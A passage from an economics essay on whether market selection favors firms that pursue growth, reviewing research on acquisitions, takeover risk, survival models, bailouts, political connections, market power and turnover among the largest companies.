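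The acquisitions themselves probably did not cause all of these losses. On average, the buyers in the 87 deals lost $2.31 for every dollar they spent, although the median was $0.73. A company that buys a worthless business loses at most what it paid, unless the purchase also damages its existing operations. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the announcements also led investors to decide the buyers had been overvalued.

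The British evidence covers more deals. *Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) describes a study of 1,143 acquisitions between 1948 and 1977. After these acquisitions, the buyers' return on assets was about four percentage points lower, compared with an average of 16.45% among companies that made no acquisitions. Studies of profits after the mid-1980s are more mixed, partly because accounting rules changed. But in the studies since 1990 that Cosh and Hughes review, buyers' shareholders either lost money when a deal was announced or roughly broke even.

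More recent American acquisitions have done better. Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos (2017), in *Value Creation from M&As*, found that companies buying other listed companies lost an average of 1.08% of their value between 1990 and 2009 but gained 1.05% between 2010 and 2015. The gain was 2.54% for deals worth at least $500 million. The paper links the change to more independent boards and to paying executives more in shares. Managers can therefore pursue growth, even through very large deals, in ways that benefit shareholders.

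### Returns after fast expansion

Shares in fast-growing companies have tended to do badly. Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, sorted American companies each year by how much their total assets had grown. The risk-adjusted return in the following year was 9.1% for the slowest-growing tenth and −10.4% for the fastest-growing tenth. Weighting companies by market value reduces the gap from 19.5 percentage points to 8.4, so much of it comes from small companies.

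Fu (2014), in *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly*, reproduced this result with data up to 2013 but attributed most of it to other causes. Many companies with shrinking assets were failing, and the standard data left out the final losses of those that stock exchanges delisted. Correcting this survivor bias eliminated the unusually high returns of shrinking companies. The fastest-growing companies had typically more than doubled their assets in a year, mostly by borrowing or selling shares. Companies that raise a lot of money from outside tend to have poor returns afterward, and once Fu accounted for this, asset growth had no separate effect on returns.

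Low returns would be weak evidence of growth-seeking even without these problems. If investors know a manager is wasting money, the share price falls at once and later returns can be normal. Poor later returns mean investors were too optimistic at first, but the expansion itself may have been sensible. Fu mentions research in which the effect was stronger among companies with low past profits and weak governance, as it would be if investors were slow to notice managers building empires. But companies that get most of their money from outside are the opposite of those in Jensen's theory, which have more cash than they can use.

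### Whether size protects managers from takeover

In Marris's model, managers who grow their firms too fast risk a takeover. This check is weak if growth itself makes a firm harder to buy. Ajit Singh (1975), in *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm*, built on his 1971 book to test whether takeovers removed the less profitable British listed companies.

Companies that were taken over were less profitable on average than the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that profitability was almost useless for telling them apart. Cosh and Hughes report that using it to classify companies for the years 1967 to 1970 would have put 46% in the wrong group, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Size was a better guide, and the largest companies were much less likely to be taken over. Singh's results therefore imply that an unprofitable company could protect itself better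 by growing than by becoming more profitable, and that the fastest way to grow might be to take over other companies.

Later British research supports this. Cosh and Hughes describe a study by Dickerson and colleagues in which making an acquisition reduced a company's risk of later takeover by 27% between 1948 and 1970, and by 32% between 1975 and 1990. Most of the effect came from the added size. In the Marris example, if size raises the cost of a takeover from $9 to $25 per $100 of assets, managers can grow the company by 8% a year rather than 7%.

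However, an earlier study of 2,839 British companies by the same group found that investment reduced the chance of takeover only a third as much as dividends did, even including the effect of the size it added. Managers would therefore have been safer paying out a spare pound than investing it. The two findings are compatible, because an acquisition adds far more to a company's size than a year's ordinary investment, but they suggest that growth protects managers mainly when it comes in large steps.

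Size has also become a weaker defense against takeover in some periods. The United States had seven takeovers worth more than $1 billion before 1980 and 63 in 1985 and 1986, according to Jensen's *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but buyers had also found new ways to borrow very large sums. Owning much of the company protects managers better than size does. Morck et al.'s *Management ownership and market valuation* cites a 1979 finding that no firm in which insiders owned more than 30% had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover.

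### Incentives or selection

Managers' incentives explain most of their pursuit of growth without selection among firms. Oil companies overspent when they had too much cash, and the worst American acquisitions came when share prices were extremely high. Returns to buyers improved within a few years of the 2008 financial crisis, too quickly for differences in firms' survival to have been the main cause. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) credits Jensen's ideas with making the governance of American firms more efficient, which would also have changed how existing firms behaved rather than which firms survived.

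This counts against step 1 of the prediction, because a company that seeks growth when it has spare cash may stop when its board changes the pay scheme. Ownership may be a more lasting influence, since a founder who controls the votes can pursue growth for decades, though they also bear more of the cost.

Size protects firms against takeover, and this is the clearest case of selection in favor of growth-seeking, but the selection is slow. Suppose half of an industry's firms make acquisitions, the other half never do, and takeovers remove 4% of the non-acquirers each year. If making acquisitions reduces this risk by 30%, takeovers remove 2.8% of the acquirers each year. After 20 years, acquirers would make up about 56% of the remaining firms, provided that they kept the same policy and none closed because of their weaker profits.

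## Which goals market selection favors in theory

Economists have usually invoked selection to argue that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit. If they are right, firms that grow at their owners' expense should die out.

### The argument for profit

Alchian (1950) pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that managers can't simply maximize profit, because they don't know in advance what each choice will earn. One choice may have a higher average profit and another a lower risk of loss, and the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which to take. He argued that economists can still predict which firms will last. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where the cars will be later.

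Alchian argues that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. It has to do better than its actual competitors, so if they are all lazy, a slightly less lazy firm will thrive.

In an essay on economic method, Friedman (1953) argued that firms that happen to maximize returns, whether by calculation, habit or chance, will prosper and have money to expand, while the others will shrink unless outsiders keep funding them. He saw little point in asking business owners whether they maximize profit, and compared it to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

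Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined the conditions this argument needs. Above all, profitable firms must expand and must keep the habits that made them profitable, just as step 1 of the prediction requires differences in growth-seeking to last. The first condition is doubtful, since profit barely predicts growth among European and American manufacturers. Selection also works only on behavior that firms try, and the most profitable behavior may change as the firms that practice it expand.

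Alchian gave imitation the role that heredity plays in biology, because firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Imitation could spread growth-seeking even if seeking growth ruins most firms that try it. For example, if 100 firms expand recklessly and only five survive and become famous, imitators who look only at those five will copy their recklessness. The five may also have succeeded through luck. *Special Issue Introduction*, a review of evolutionary theories of strategy, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck lasts from year to year and is occasionally extreme. In that model, very good results increasingly reflect luck as time passes, and selection can favor less skilled firms.

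### Hurting rivals

A firm with market power, meaning it can affect the market price, can sometimes survive better by giving up profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this can happen when its profit-maximizing rivals lose more profit as a result than it does.

Suppose two companies, A and B, make identical lamps for $40 each and have fixed costs of $250,000 a month. The price in dollars is 100 minus their total output in thousands. If each company maximizes its own profit given what the other makes, both make 20,000 lamps. Company A could instead try to maximize its lead over B. Before fixed costs, which cancel out, the difference between their profits in thousands of dollars is

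(60 − a − b) × (a − b),

where a and b are their outputs in thousands. The slope with respect to a is 60 − 2a, so the lead is greatest when A makes 30,000 lamps, whatever B does.

| A's lamps | B's lamps | Price | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | $60 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | $50 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | $55 | $200,000 | −$25,000 |
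| 30,000 | 30,000 | $40 | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |

If B keeps making 20,000 lamps, A's monthly profit falls by $100,000, but B's falls by $200,000 and B can no longer cover its costs. B's most profitable response is to cut output to 15,000, but it still loses money. Once B closes, A can sell 30,000 lamps at $70 each and make a profit of $650,000 a month.

A manager who simply wanted higher sales might also have made 30,000 lamps, so growth-seeking could spread in such a market. But the example assumes that nobody replaces B, lends it money to hold out or copies A's strategy. If a new company enters each time a rival leaves, A has to keep its output high. If B also makes 30,000 lamps, both lose heavily. In a market with hundreds of small producers, no firm can move the price enough to hurt the others, so extra output harms only the firm that makes it. Restaurants and builders are closer to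 that case than to the duopoly.

### Paying owners or staying in business

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that a firm run to maximize the value of payouts to its owners will eventually fail. Their model resembles the random walk of organizational capital, except that the firm also decides how much of its capital to pay out.

Capital protects the firm against losses, but owners would rather have a dollar now than later. Each extra dollar of reserves adds less protection than the one before. The best policy for the owners is therefore a ceiling: pay out nothing while capital is below it and everything above it. Write m for average yearly earnings, s² for their variance and r for the rate at which owners discount future payouts. When the firm has only one way of doing business, the ceiling b satisfies

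exp[(λ + θ)b] = (λ/θ)²,

where θ and −λ are the positive and negative solutions of (s²/2)x² + mx − r = 0.

If a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and its owners discount at 10% a year, then θ is 0.085, λ is 0.585 and the ceiling is about $5.7 million. Because the firm never holds more than that, a long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and such a run is certain to come eventually. Starting from the ceiling, the firm lasts 27.5 years on average.

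A firm that instead pays out a fixed amount w each year, smaller than m, can build up reserves without limit. If it starts with capital k, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)k/s²],

which is the earlier ruin formula with payouts deducted from performance. The table compares policies for a firm that starts with $5.7 million.

| Payout policy | Value to owners | Chance of never failing |
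|---|---|---|
| Everything above $5.7 million | $10.0 million | 0% |
| $800,000 a year | $6.4 million | 44% |
| $500,000 a year | $4.4 million | 76% |
| Nothing | $0 | 94% |

Dutta and Radner show that a firm can attract investors without maximizing their payouts. If the market return is 8% and a firm could earn its investors 12%, it can offer them 8% and use the rest to build reserves. This requires that some firms be more productive than the last ones to get funding, or that starting a firm involve no unrecoverable costs. The result holds even if firms can copy the best technology, as long as copying takes some time, however little. If anyone could copy it instantly and without limit, only firms that maximized payouts would get funding.

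The theorem also allows new firms to enter every year, but the mix of firms can change very slowly. If ten payout-maximizing firms and one permanent firm open each year, and the payout-maximizers last 27.5 years on average, their number levels off at about 275. The permanent firms need 275 years to match them. Even then, the permanent firms might not control most of the economy. Dutta and Radner mention another model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive become the great majority but the few remaining profit-maximizers hold most of the wealth.

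Two of the model's assumptions often fail in real markets. The first is that firms in trouble cannot raise new money, when sometimes they can. Dutta and Radner reply that a payout-maximizing firm would need rescuing repeatedly, and would eventually close if each rescue cost more than the last. The second assumption, that nobody can take over a firm, matters more for listed companies. The firm that pays out $500,000 a year is worth $4.4 million to its owners but holds $5.7 million in cash. If the cash is accessible, a buyer could profit by closing the firm and keeping the cash.

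### Patience and outside money

The result differs when firms face no random shocks. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled this case with owners who can expand only by reinvesting what the firm earns. Profit-maximizers then drive out firms with consistently lower returns, provided that the owners of both are equally patient.

If owners differ in patience, a more patient owner's firm can outgrow a more profitable one because its owner reinvests more. Suppose firm A earns 10% a year on the money invested in it and its owner reinvests 92% of the revenue. It grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.92, or 1.012, each year. Firm B earns only 6%, but its owner reinvests 97%, so it grows by a factor of 1.06 × 0.97, or 1.028. If they start at the same size, B will be more than twice as large as A after 50 years.

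The most efficient firms can also lose because of unstable prices. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, customers want two goods in nearly fixed proportions, and the most efficient producers each specialize in one. When one specialist has too much capital, it produces so much that its price collapses and it loses much of its capital. Then the same happens to the other. Two less efficient firms with a more balanced output can end up with all the capital. In simulations, an efficient newcomer lost its capital even when it started with a third of the total.

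Outside finance weakens selection for profit further, because a firm can then survive as long as investors are willing to fund it. Blume and Easley describe a market with two investors. The first always puts an eighth of his money into a technology that produces 20% less than an available alternative. The second avoids that technology but wrongly assumes that prices never move. The second drives out the first only if he starts with at least 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise the first investor survives and keeps funding the inefficient technology, because the rest of his money often happens to go into investments with high returns.

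The version of the model that most clearly favors profit-maximizers is the less realistic one, because real markets have both newcomers and outside finance. It fits best where owners rely on their own earnings, as in many small family businesses.

### How much to stake on growth

In an earlier paper (1992), Blume and Easley studied investors who repeatedly put their wealth into risky assets. If all investors save the same share of their wealth, wealth shifts over time to those who maximize the expected logarithm of its growth. This differs from maximizing expected growth because gains and losses multiply. For example, an investor who loses 50% and then gains 50% has 75% of the original money.

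Suppose a project either doubles the money a firm stakes on it in a year or loses 60% of it, with equal chance. The firm keeps the rest of its capital in cash. If it stakes a share f of its capital, that capital is multiplied by 1 + f in a good year and 1 − 0.6f in a bad one. Its expected growth is 0.2f, which is highest when it stakes everything. The expected logarithm of its growth is

½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.6f).

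This is highest where the slope is zero, so

1/(1 + f) = 0.6/(1 − 0.6f),

which gives f = 1/3. The typical firm in the table has ten good years and ten bad ones.

| Share staked | Expected growth a year | Typical growth a year | Typical value of $100 after 20 years | Average value of $100 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 3.3% | 2.5% | $163 | $193 |
| One third | 6.7% | 3.3% | $191 | $364 |
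| Two thirds | 13.3% | 0% | $100 | $1,222 |
| Everything | 20% | −10.6% | $11 | $3,834 |

A good year and a bad year together multiply the capital of a firm that stakes everything by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so the typical such firm shrinks. The average capital of these firms is high only because a few have unusually many good years. If two firms face the same good and bad years, then after 20 years the one that stakes everything has a 13% chance of being ahead of the one that stakes a third of its capital. After 100 years, the chance is about 0.3%.

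How selection divides capital between bold and cautious firms depends on whether firms have their good and bad years together. Suppose two groups start with equal capital, and firms in the bold group stake everything while firms in the other stake a third. If all firms have the same ten good years and ten bad years, the bold group holds 5% of the capital after 20 years. If each group instead has a million firms and every firm's luck is independent, the bold group holds about 91%, although three quarters of its firms have less than they started with. Real industries fall somewhere between these cases, because booms and recessions affect many firms at once.

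The 1992 theorem concerns a fixed group of investors in the same market who keep their investment rules and can't replace lost money from outside. Real firms can raise new capital after a disaster, newcomers can enter with new money, and losers can copy the winners. Blume and Easley only conjecture that the rule also applies to firms' revenues. Even among investors, market selection may not produce good decisions. In a model by the economist LeBaron, wealth flowed to the best forecasting methods when investors had logarithmic preferences, meaning that they valued each percentage gain equally. When they had other preferences, it flowed to methods far from the best.

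### Reserves, caution, size and the pursuit of growth

In Dutta and Radner's model, retained earnings protect a firm only while it still has them, so a firm that spends them on growth can lose that protection. Suppose the firm with $5.7 million pays nothing to its owners and loses $500,000 a year on new branches. Its chance of never failing is 76%, the same as if it had paid that $500,000 a year to its owners. If it had kept the money, the chance would be 94%. If the branches also made its earnings more volatile, the chance would fall below 76%.

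Firms that want above all to survive also choose different projects from firms that want to grow. Dutta and Radner show that a firm whose main goal is survival should choose the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. Suppose a project would double our firm's average earnings to $2 million a year but raise their standard deviation from $2 million to $5 million. If the firm made no payouts, its chance of ever failing would rise from 6% to 40%. A cautious manager would therefore reject the project, though a growth-seeking one might accept it.

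In the staking example, owners who care only about expected wealth would want the firm to stake everything, so a manager who did so would be serving them and would not be growth-seeking in the sense used here. A manager who staked only a third would be more cautious than the owners wanted, but would usually have the larger firm after 20 years.

A firm's size can change independently of its reserves. A firm can build up reserves without hiring anyone, and it can double in size by borrowing to buy a rival, which exposes it to larger losses without adding capital to absorb them. Selection may still favor size for reasons unrelated to reserves. *Special Issue Introduction* describes a theory by William Barnett in which large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them even when they compete badly. Small organizations lack that protection, so the ones that survive tend to be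 strong competitors. Where this theory holds, seeking growth could improve a firm's chances of survival if the firm became large before its reserves ran out.

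## Bailouts, political connections and market power

A large firm can outlast its rivals without being more efficient. A government may rescue it, politicians may do it favors, or it may face so little competition that it can survive even if it is badly run. If size brings such protection, growth-seeking firms that become large enough will be safer, as step 3 of the prediction requires.

### How an expected bailout lowers borrowing costs

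Investors call a bank "too big to fail" when they expect the government to rescue it because its collapse would damage the whole financial system. No law promises the rescue. But the expectation saves the bank money every year, even if it never gets into trouble, because lenders charge less when they expect to get their money back. The extra interest they need to cover their expected losses is roughly

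chance of insolvency × chance of no bailout × share of the loan lost.

Suppose a bank owes $100 billion and has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent each year, in which case its lenders would lose half their money without a bailout.

| Chance of a bailout | Extra interest | Cost a year | Saving from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | $1,000 million | None |
| 87% | 0.13% | $130 million | $870 million |
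| 95% | 0.05% | $50 million | $950 million |

The 95% and 87% are close to real estimates from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) inferred the chance of a bailout from the market prices of debt and shares in six very large American banks. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarizes their results. Before the crisis, prices implied about a 95% chance that the government would rescue such a bank. That chance later fell to between 80% and 90%, with an average of about 87%.

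Berndt and colleagues also found that, for a given risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow from professional investors after the crisis. Borrowing costs can rise this much even when the guarantee is still worth almost as much as before. In the example, the extra interest rises by 160% when the chance of a bailout falls from 95% to 87%, yet the bank keeps 92% of its original saving.

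The guarantee also reduces the extra interest a bank pays for taking more risk. If the bank doubles its chance of insolvency to 4%, lenders without a guarantee will charge another $1 billion a year, but lenders who see a 95% chance of a bailout will charge only another $50 million. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) found this effect in American bonds. Before 2012, interest rates responded less to risk for the largest tenth of financial firms than for smaller ones. Size made no such difference outside finance, so the cause was probably the guarantee rather than some general benefit of being large.

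Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small financial firms from 2012 to 2020. This is hard to reconcile with an 87% chance of a bailout, but their group of large firms, the largest tenth, includes many that are much smaller than the six giants. Their comparison would also miss any guarantee that investors assume covers small firms too.

The guarantee can also make shares cheaper to issue. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2020) estimates how much lower a return shareholders demanded from banks that regulators consider important to the whole system than from other large banks. The annual gap was 1.57 percentage points before the crisis, 2.37 points between the crisis and the reforms that began in 2011, and 1.37 points from then until 2019. It narrowed in Europe and the United States but not in Asia. The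 Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) concludes that these banks' funding advantage shrank after the reforms but remained at least as large as before the crisis. It warns that the pre-crisis years are a doubtful benchmark because markets were underestimating risk.

### Growing to get the guarantee

Some banks seem to have paid to become too big to fail. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?* (2013), Brewer and Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight deals that took them past $100 billion in assets.

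A bank that has the guarantee can also profit from growing further. The bank in the example can borrow at 0.05% above the safe rate, so it can profit from assets that earn 0.5% above that rate, while a bank without a guarantee would lose money on them. Darrell Duffie argues in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* that subsidized borrowing used to drive rapid growth at the largest banks but no longer does.

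A bank that grows because the guarantee makes growth profitable for its owners is not growth-seeking in the sense used here. But a bank whose managers expanded it to increase their own pay gets the same guarantee.

A rescue does not always save the firm. In 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Bear Stearns' lenders got their money back, but the firm disappeared, so it counts as an exit by merger. Later that year the government saved the insurer AIG but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, although it was larger than Bear Stearns.

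### Rescues of politically connected companies

Governments also rescue companies outside banking, and political ties make a rescue more likely. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) studied 450 politically connected listed companies in 35 countries from 1997 to 2002. In most, a member of parliament, minister or head of state was a top officer or controlled at least 10% of shareholder votes. The rest had looser ties, such as a friendship or a relative in government. The researchers matched each company with an unconnected one of similar market value in the same industry, usually in the same country.

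Governments bailed out 51 of the politically connected companies (11.3%) and 20 of the others (4.4%). The two groups were about equally profitable in most years, so the connected companies probably did not get into trouble more often, and governments rescued more of those that did. Among the rescued companies, the connected ones performed worse than the others, both at the time of the bailout and over the next two years.

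Larger companies were also more likely to get a bailout. In the simplest version of the analysis, a political connection multiplied the odds of a bailout by about 2.2, and being ten times as large multiplied them by about 2.3. The size figure assumes base-10 logarithms, because natural logarithms would imply almost no bailouts. An owner seeking protection would usually find it easier to appoint a politically connected director than to make the company ten times as large.

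The result depends heavily on countries in financial trouble. Malaysia and Thailand account for 28 of the 51 bailouts of connected companies. In countries that received no loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, governments rescued 14 of 275 connected companies and 7 of the 275 companies matched to them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

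Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, used Italian records from 1993 to 2014 to study much lower-level political ties. They counted a firm as connected in any year when it employed a local politician, such as a town councilor with a second job. Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power*, a summary of the research, reports that on average 4.5% of firms in an industry were connected, but connected firms had a third of all employees.

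The model explains why politically connected firms tend to be large. If a connection costs €50,000 a year and saves a firm 1% of its revenue by speeding up permits and other paperwork, it pays only for firms with revenue above €5 million.

Connected firms were less likely to exit, even compared with unconnected firms of the same size, industry and market share. Estimates in the working-paper version, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), imply the following differences between otherwise similar firms.

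| Difference between the firms | Difference in hazard rate |
|---|---|
| One employs a local politician | 8% lower |
| One employs a politician from the local majority party | 10% lower |
| One employs a high-ranking local politician, such as a mayor | 24% lower |
| One has twice as many employees | 25% lower |
| One has ten times as many employees | 62% lower |

These figures put a rough upper limit on how much such connections contribute to the safety of large firms. If every firm with 100 employees had a politician on its payroll and no firm with ten employees did, the connection would account for about 8% of the gap between their log hazard rates, or 22% if every politician were a mayor. The true share must be smaller, because many large firms employ no politician. But the records don't cover other kinds of influence. Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) review research on lobbying, campaign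 contributions and the hiring of former officials, which can bring firms government contracts, cheaper debt and lighter enforcement.

Connected firms also added employees about three percentage points a year faster than similar unconnected firms, while their productivity grew slightly more slowly. Politicians might prefer to work for firms that are already expanding. To test this, Akcigit and colleagues used very close elections, whose winners are largely a matter of luck, and compared firms that employed politicians from the winning side with firms that employed politicians from the losing side. Firms on the winning side grew more in size but not in productivity.

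The election test is good evidence that political power causes growth. But Microeconomic Insights reports that firms on the losing side did especially badly, so a connection can hurt a firm when power changes hands. The test covers growth rather than survival, so connected firms' lower hazard rates may partly reflect other strengths.

The largest firm in each local market tended to employ the most politicians relative to its office staff and to apply for the fewest patents. Markets with a larger share of politically connected firms also had slightly less entry by new firms. Where the connected share was ten percentage points higher, the entry rate was 0.3 points lower. In the researchers' model, connections raise Italian output by an estimated 1.2% by easing bureaucracy but lower it by 3% in the long run by weakening innovation and competition.

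### Market power and markups

Market power lets a firm charge well above its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The ratio of price to marginal cost is called the markup. Suppose two companies each sell 100,000 lamps a year, with a marginal cost of $40 per lamp and annual fixed costs of $300,000. One has many rivals and charges $44, so it earns $100,000 a year. The other has few rivals and charges $60, so it earns $1.7 million. If the cost of materials rises by $4 per lamp and neither company can raise its price, the first will lose $300,000 a year and the second will still earn $1.3 million.

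A high markup protects a firm only if it brings profit. If the second company has to spend another $1.6 million a year on design and advertising to sell its lamps at $60, it too earns only $100,000, and the same rise in costs will produce the same loss.

Companies do not publish their marginal costs, so economists infer markups from what firms spend on an input such as labor or materials. Write α for the share of revenue that a firm spends on the input, and θ for the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it. Using 1% more costs α% of revenue and adds θ% to output. Marginal cost is the added cost divided by the added output, which works out to price × α/θ. Therefore

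markup = θ/α.

If θ is 0.9 and the firm spends 75% of its revenue on the input, its markup is 1.2, so its price is 20% above marginal cost.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power*, applied this method to listed American companies and found that the average markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Most of the increase came from companies with high markups, and the median markup hardly changed.

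James Traina objected in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) that their measure of inputs left out most spending on marketing and management, which had become a larger part of companies' costs. When he included this spending, the estimated rise in markups was much smaller. The disagreement is partly about whether spending like the lamp company's advertising is a fixed cost or part of the cost of selling each lamp.

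Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, raised a more basic problem. Company accounts usually show revenue rather than the number of units sold. A firm with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so if it maximizes profit, 1% more output raises its revenue by only (1/markup)%. A researcher who uses revenue in place of output will therefore estimate θ/markup instead of θ. But α also equals θ/markup, so dividing this estimate by α gives 1 whatever the true markup is. This makes markup estimates based on company accounts a weak guide to how much market power protects large firms.

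Even perfect measurements would not settle that question, because greater efficiency also raises markups. If the company that sells lamps for $44 cuts its marginal cost from $40 to $30, its markup will rise from 1.10 to 1.47, even though it has as many rivals as before.

### Keeping rivals out and buying them

Patents, licenses and expensive equipment can keep new rivals out, which protects the firms already in an industry, including small and inefficient ones, as in Hopenhayn's model. When a city issues few taxi licenses, both a driver who holds one and a large taxi company benefit.

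Dominant firms can buy young rivals more easily than other firms can. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year without competition, but it and a newcomer would earn $30 million each if they competed. Buying the newcomer would then save the dominant company $70 million a year in lost profit. Both sides gain from a sale at any price equivalent to between $30 million and $70 million a year, but customers pay more than they would if the two companies competed.

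Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied such deals among drug companies in *Killer Acquisitions*. Buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it would have competed with one of their own. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to stop a future competitor. Purchases of young rivals also raise the exit rate of small firms, even when the founders become rich.

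### Recent rescues and government stakes

Recent rescues suggest that a firm's importance to its government can matter more than its size. The Latvian airline airBaltic was restructuring under American bankruptcy law in November 2026 when ministers said it would run out of money by mid-December. A lender would provide €125 million only if the state guaranteed €175 million, to cover the loan and its interest (Nozare.lv, 2026, *Valsts plāno sniegt 175 miljonu eiro galvojumu "airBaltic" restrukturizācijai*). The European Commission approved the guarantee on December 1 (Cavling, 2026, *De räddar det krisande flygbolaget*). Public money is thus protecting airBaltic against Ryanair, a far larger airline whose chief executive has long objected to state rescues of competitors.

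AirAsia has about 60% of Malaysia's domestic air traffic (CNA, *Malaysia weighing how to aid AirAsia without risking public funds*, 2026). In late November the finance minister said that Malaysia would require priority over other lenders if it helped the airline (AsiaOne, *Malaysia wants priority over other lenders if it backs AirAsia*, 2026). Lopez (2026) notes in *Troubled AirAsia needs some government indulgence, not a blank cheque* that Malaysia has repeatedly used public funds to support troubled companies, which is consistent with the many Malaysian bailouts in the study by Faccio and colleagues.

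The US government has been buying stakes in companies. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts 37 deals worth $27.6 billion between January 2025 and July 2026, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the number of companies at 40 by late October, though no agency publishes an official list. Many of the deals are investments in industries the government considers strategic, such as critical minerals, rather than rescues. A company does not have to be large to qualify, since the companies range from Intel to quantum-computing startups (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*).

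### The costs of being large

Competition authorities can also block a dominant firm's acquisitions, restrict its conduct or break it up, as the American courts did to Standard Oil in 1911. Breakups are rare. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search ordered it to share some data with rivals but let it keep its Chrome browser. Two months later another judge rejected the government's case for making Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Antitrust law therefore limits what a dominant firm can gain from growing, especially by acquisition, but rarely threatens its survival.

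Regulation is a steadier cost for large banks, which have to hold extra capital and issue debt that can absorb losses. The Financial Stability Board found that after the reforms, systemically important banks became less profitable relative to other banks and lost market share at home. Acharya and colleagues note that to avoid such rules, the insurer MetLife sued successfully to remove its "systemically important" label, and General Electric reorganized to become smaller. Both companies apparently expected the rules to cost them more than any implicit guarantee was worth.

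Resolution rules let regulators take control of a failing bank and impose losses on its shareholders and lenders while keeping essential services running for customers. Managers can also lose their jobs, so the bank's size no longer protects the people who chose to expand it.

Regulators had used these rules on only three systemically important banks by the time of the Financial Stability Board's evaluation, according to *Too-big-to-fail banks mostly a thing of the past, say regulators*. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with the help of public guarantees, instead of carrying out the resolution plan for Credit Suisse.

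Voters and the press may also resent rescues. The Canadian Affairs editorial *Why is Ottawa bailing out Canada’s airlines?* (2026) argues that a government loan program makes taxpayers bear risks that belong to investors. Companies can also lose political favor when the politician who grants it dies or leaves power. Faccio and colleagues cite research showing that the shares of Indonesian companies linked to President Suharto fell on bad news about his health.

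### How much of large firms' safety this explains

Of these protections, only the bank guarantee clearly depends on size. Political connections are more worthwhile for large firms, but small firms can have them too. Market power comes from having a large share of a market, and that market may be tiny. The only pharmacy on an island can have more power over its prices than a carmaker with 100,000 employees and ten strong rivals. Growth itself brings little protection, except when it makes a bank large enough that investors expect a rescue.

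Bailouts cannot explain why large firms in general exit less often than small ones. In Spain the exit rate is already down to 0.6% among firms with ten or more employees, and nearly all of these are far too small for a government to rescue. Political connections like those in Italy explain at most a modest part of the difference in exit rates. Market power's contribution is harder to judge, because markups are difficult to measure and efficient firms also have high markups.

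These protections could still have a large effect on who controls the economy. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms, and the ten largest employ half of all workers. If bailouts cut the annual hazard rate of those ten from 2% to 1%, the average hazard rate across all firms falls by only 0.01 percentage points, but the share of workers whose employer exits each year falls by 0.5 percentage points.

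## Turnover among the largest companies

Business writers often warn that the largest companies are disappearing faster than ever, although these companies should be the safest if size protects firms. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘It doesn't matter if you're selling bananas, airplanes, or whatever’* that the average company stayed in the S&P 500 for 61 years in 1958 but only about 15 in 2026. The S&P 500 is an index of 500 leading companies on American stock exchanges, chosen by a committee.

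### Where the tenure figures come from

The claim goes back to *Creative destruction*, a 2001 book by McKinsey consultants Foster and Kaplan. They wrote that companies on the first S&P index, a list of 90 from the 1920s, stayed on it for 65 years on average, but that by 1998 the average "anticipated" tenure was 10 years. Another consultancy, Innosight, has since published its own figures every two years, and most recent articles repeat those.

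The early figures can't be records of how long companies actually stayed. In 1998 the first index was little more than 70 years old, so an average stay of 65 years would mean hardly any company had left. The 61 years for 1958 is even less plausible as a record, because the index had expanded to 500 companies only the year before.

The figures are almost certainly projections from the rate of turnover:

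average tenure = number of members / number replaced each year.

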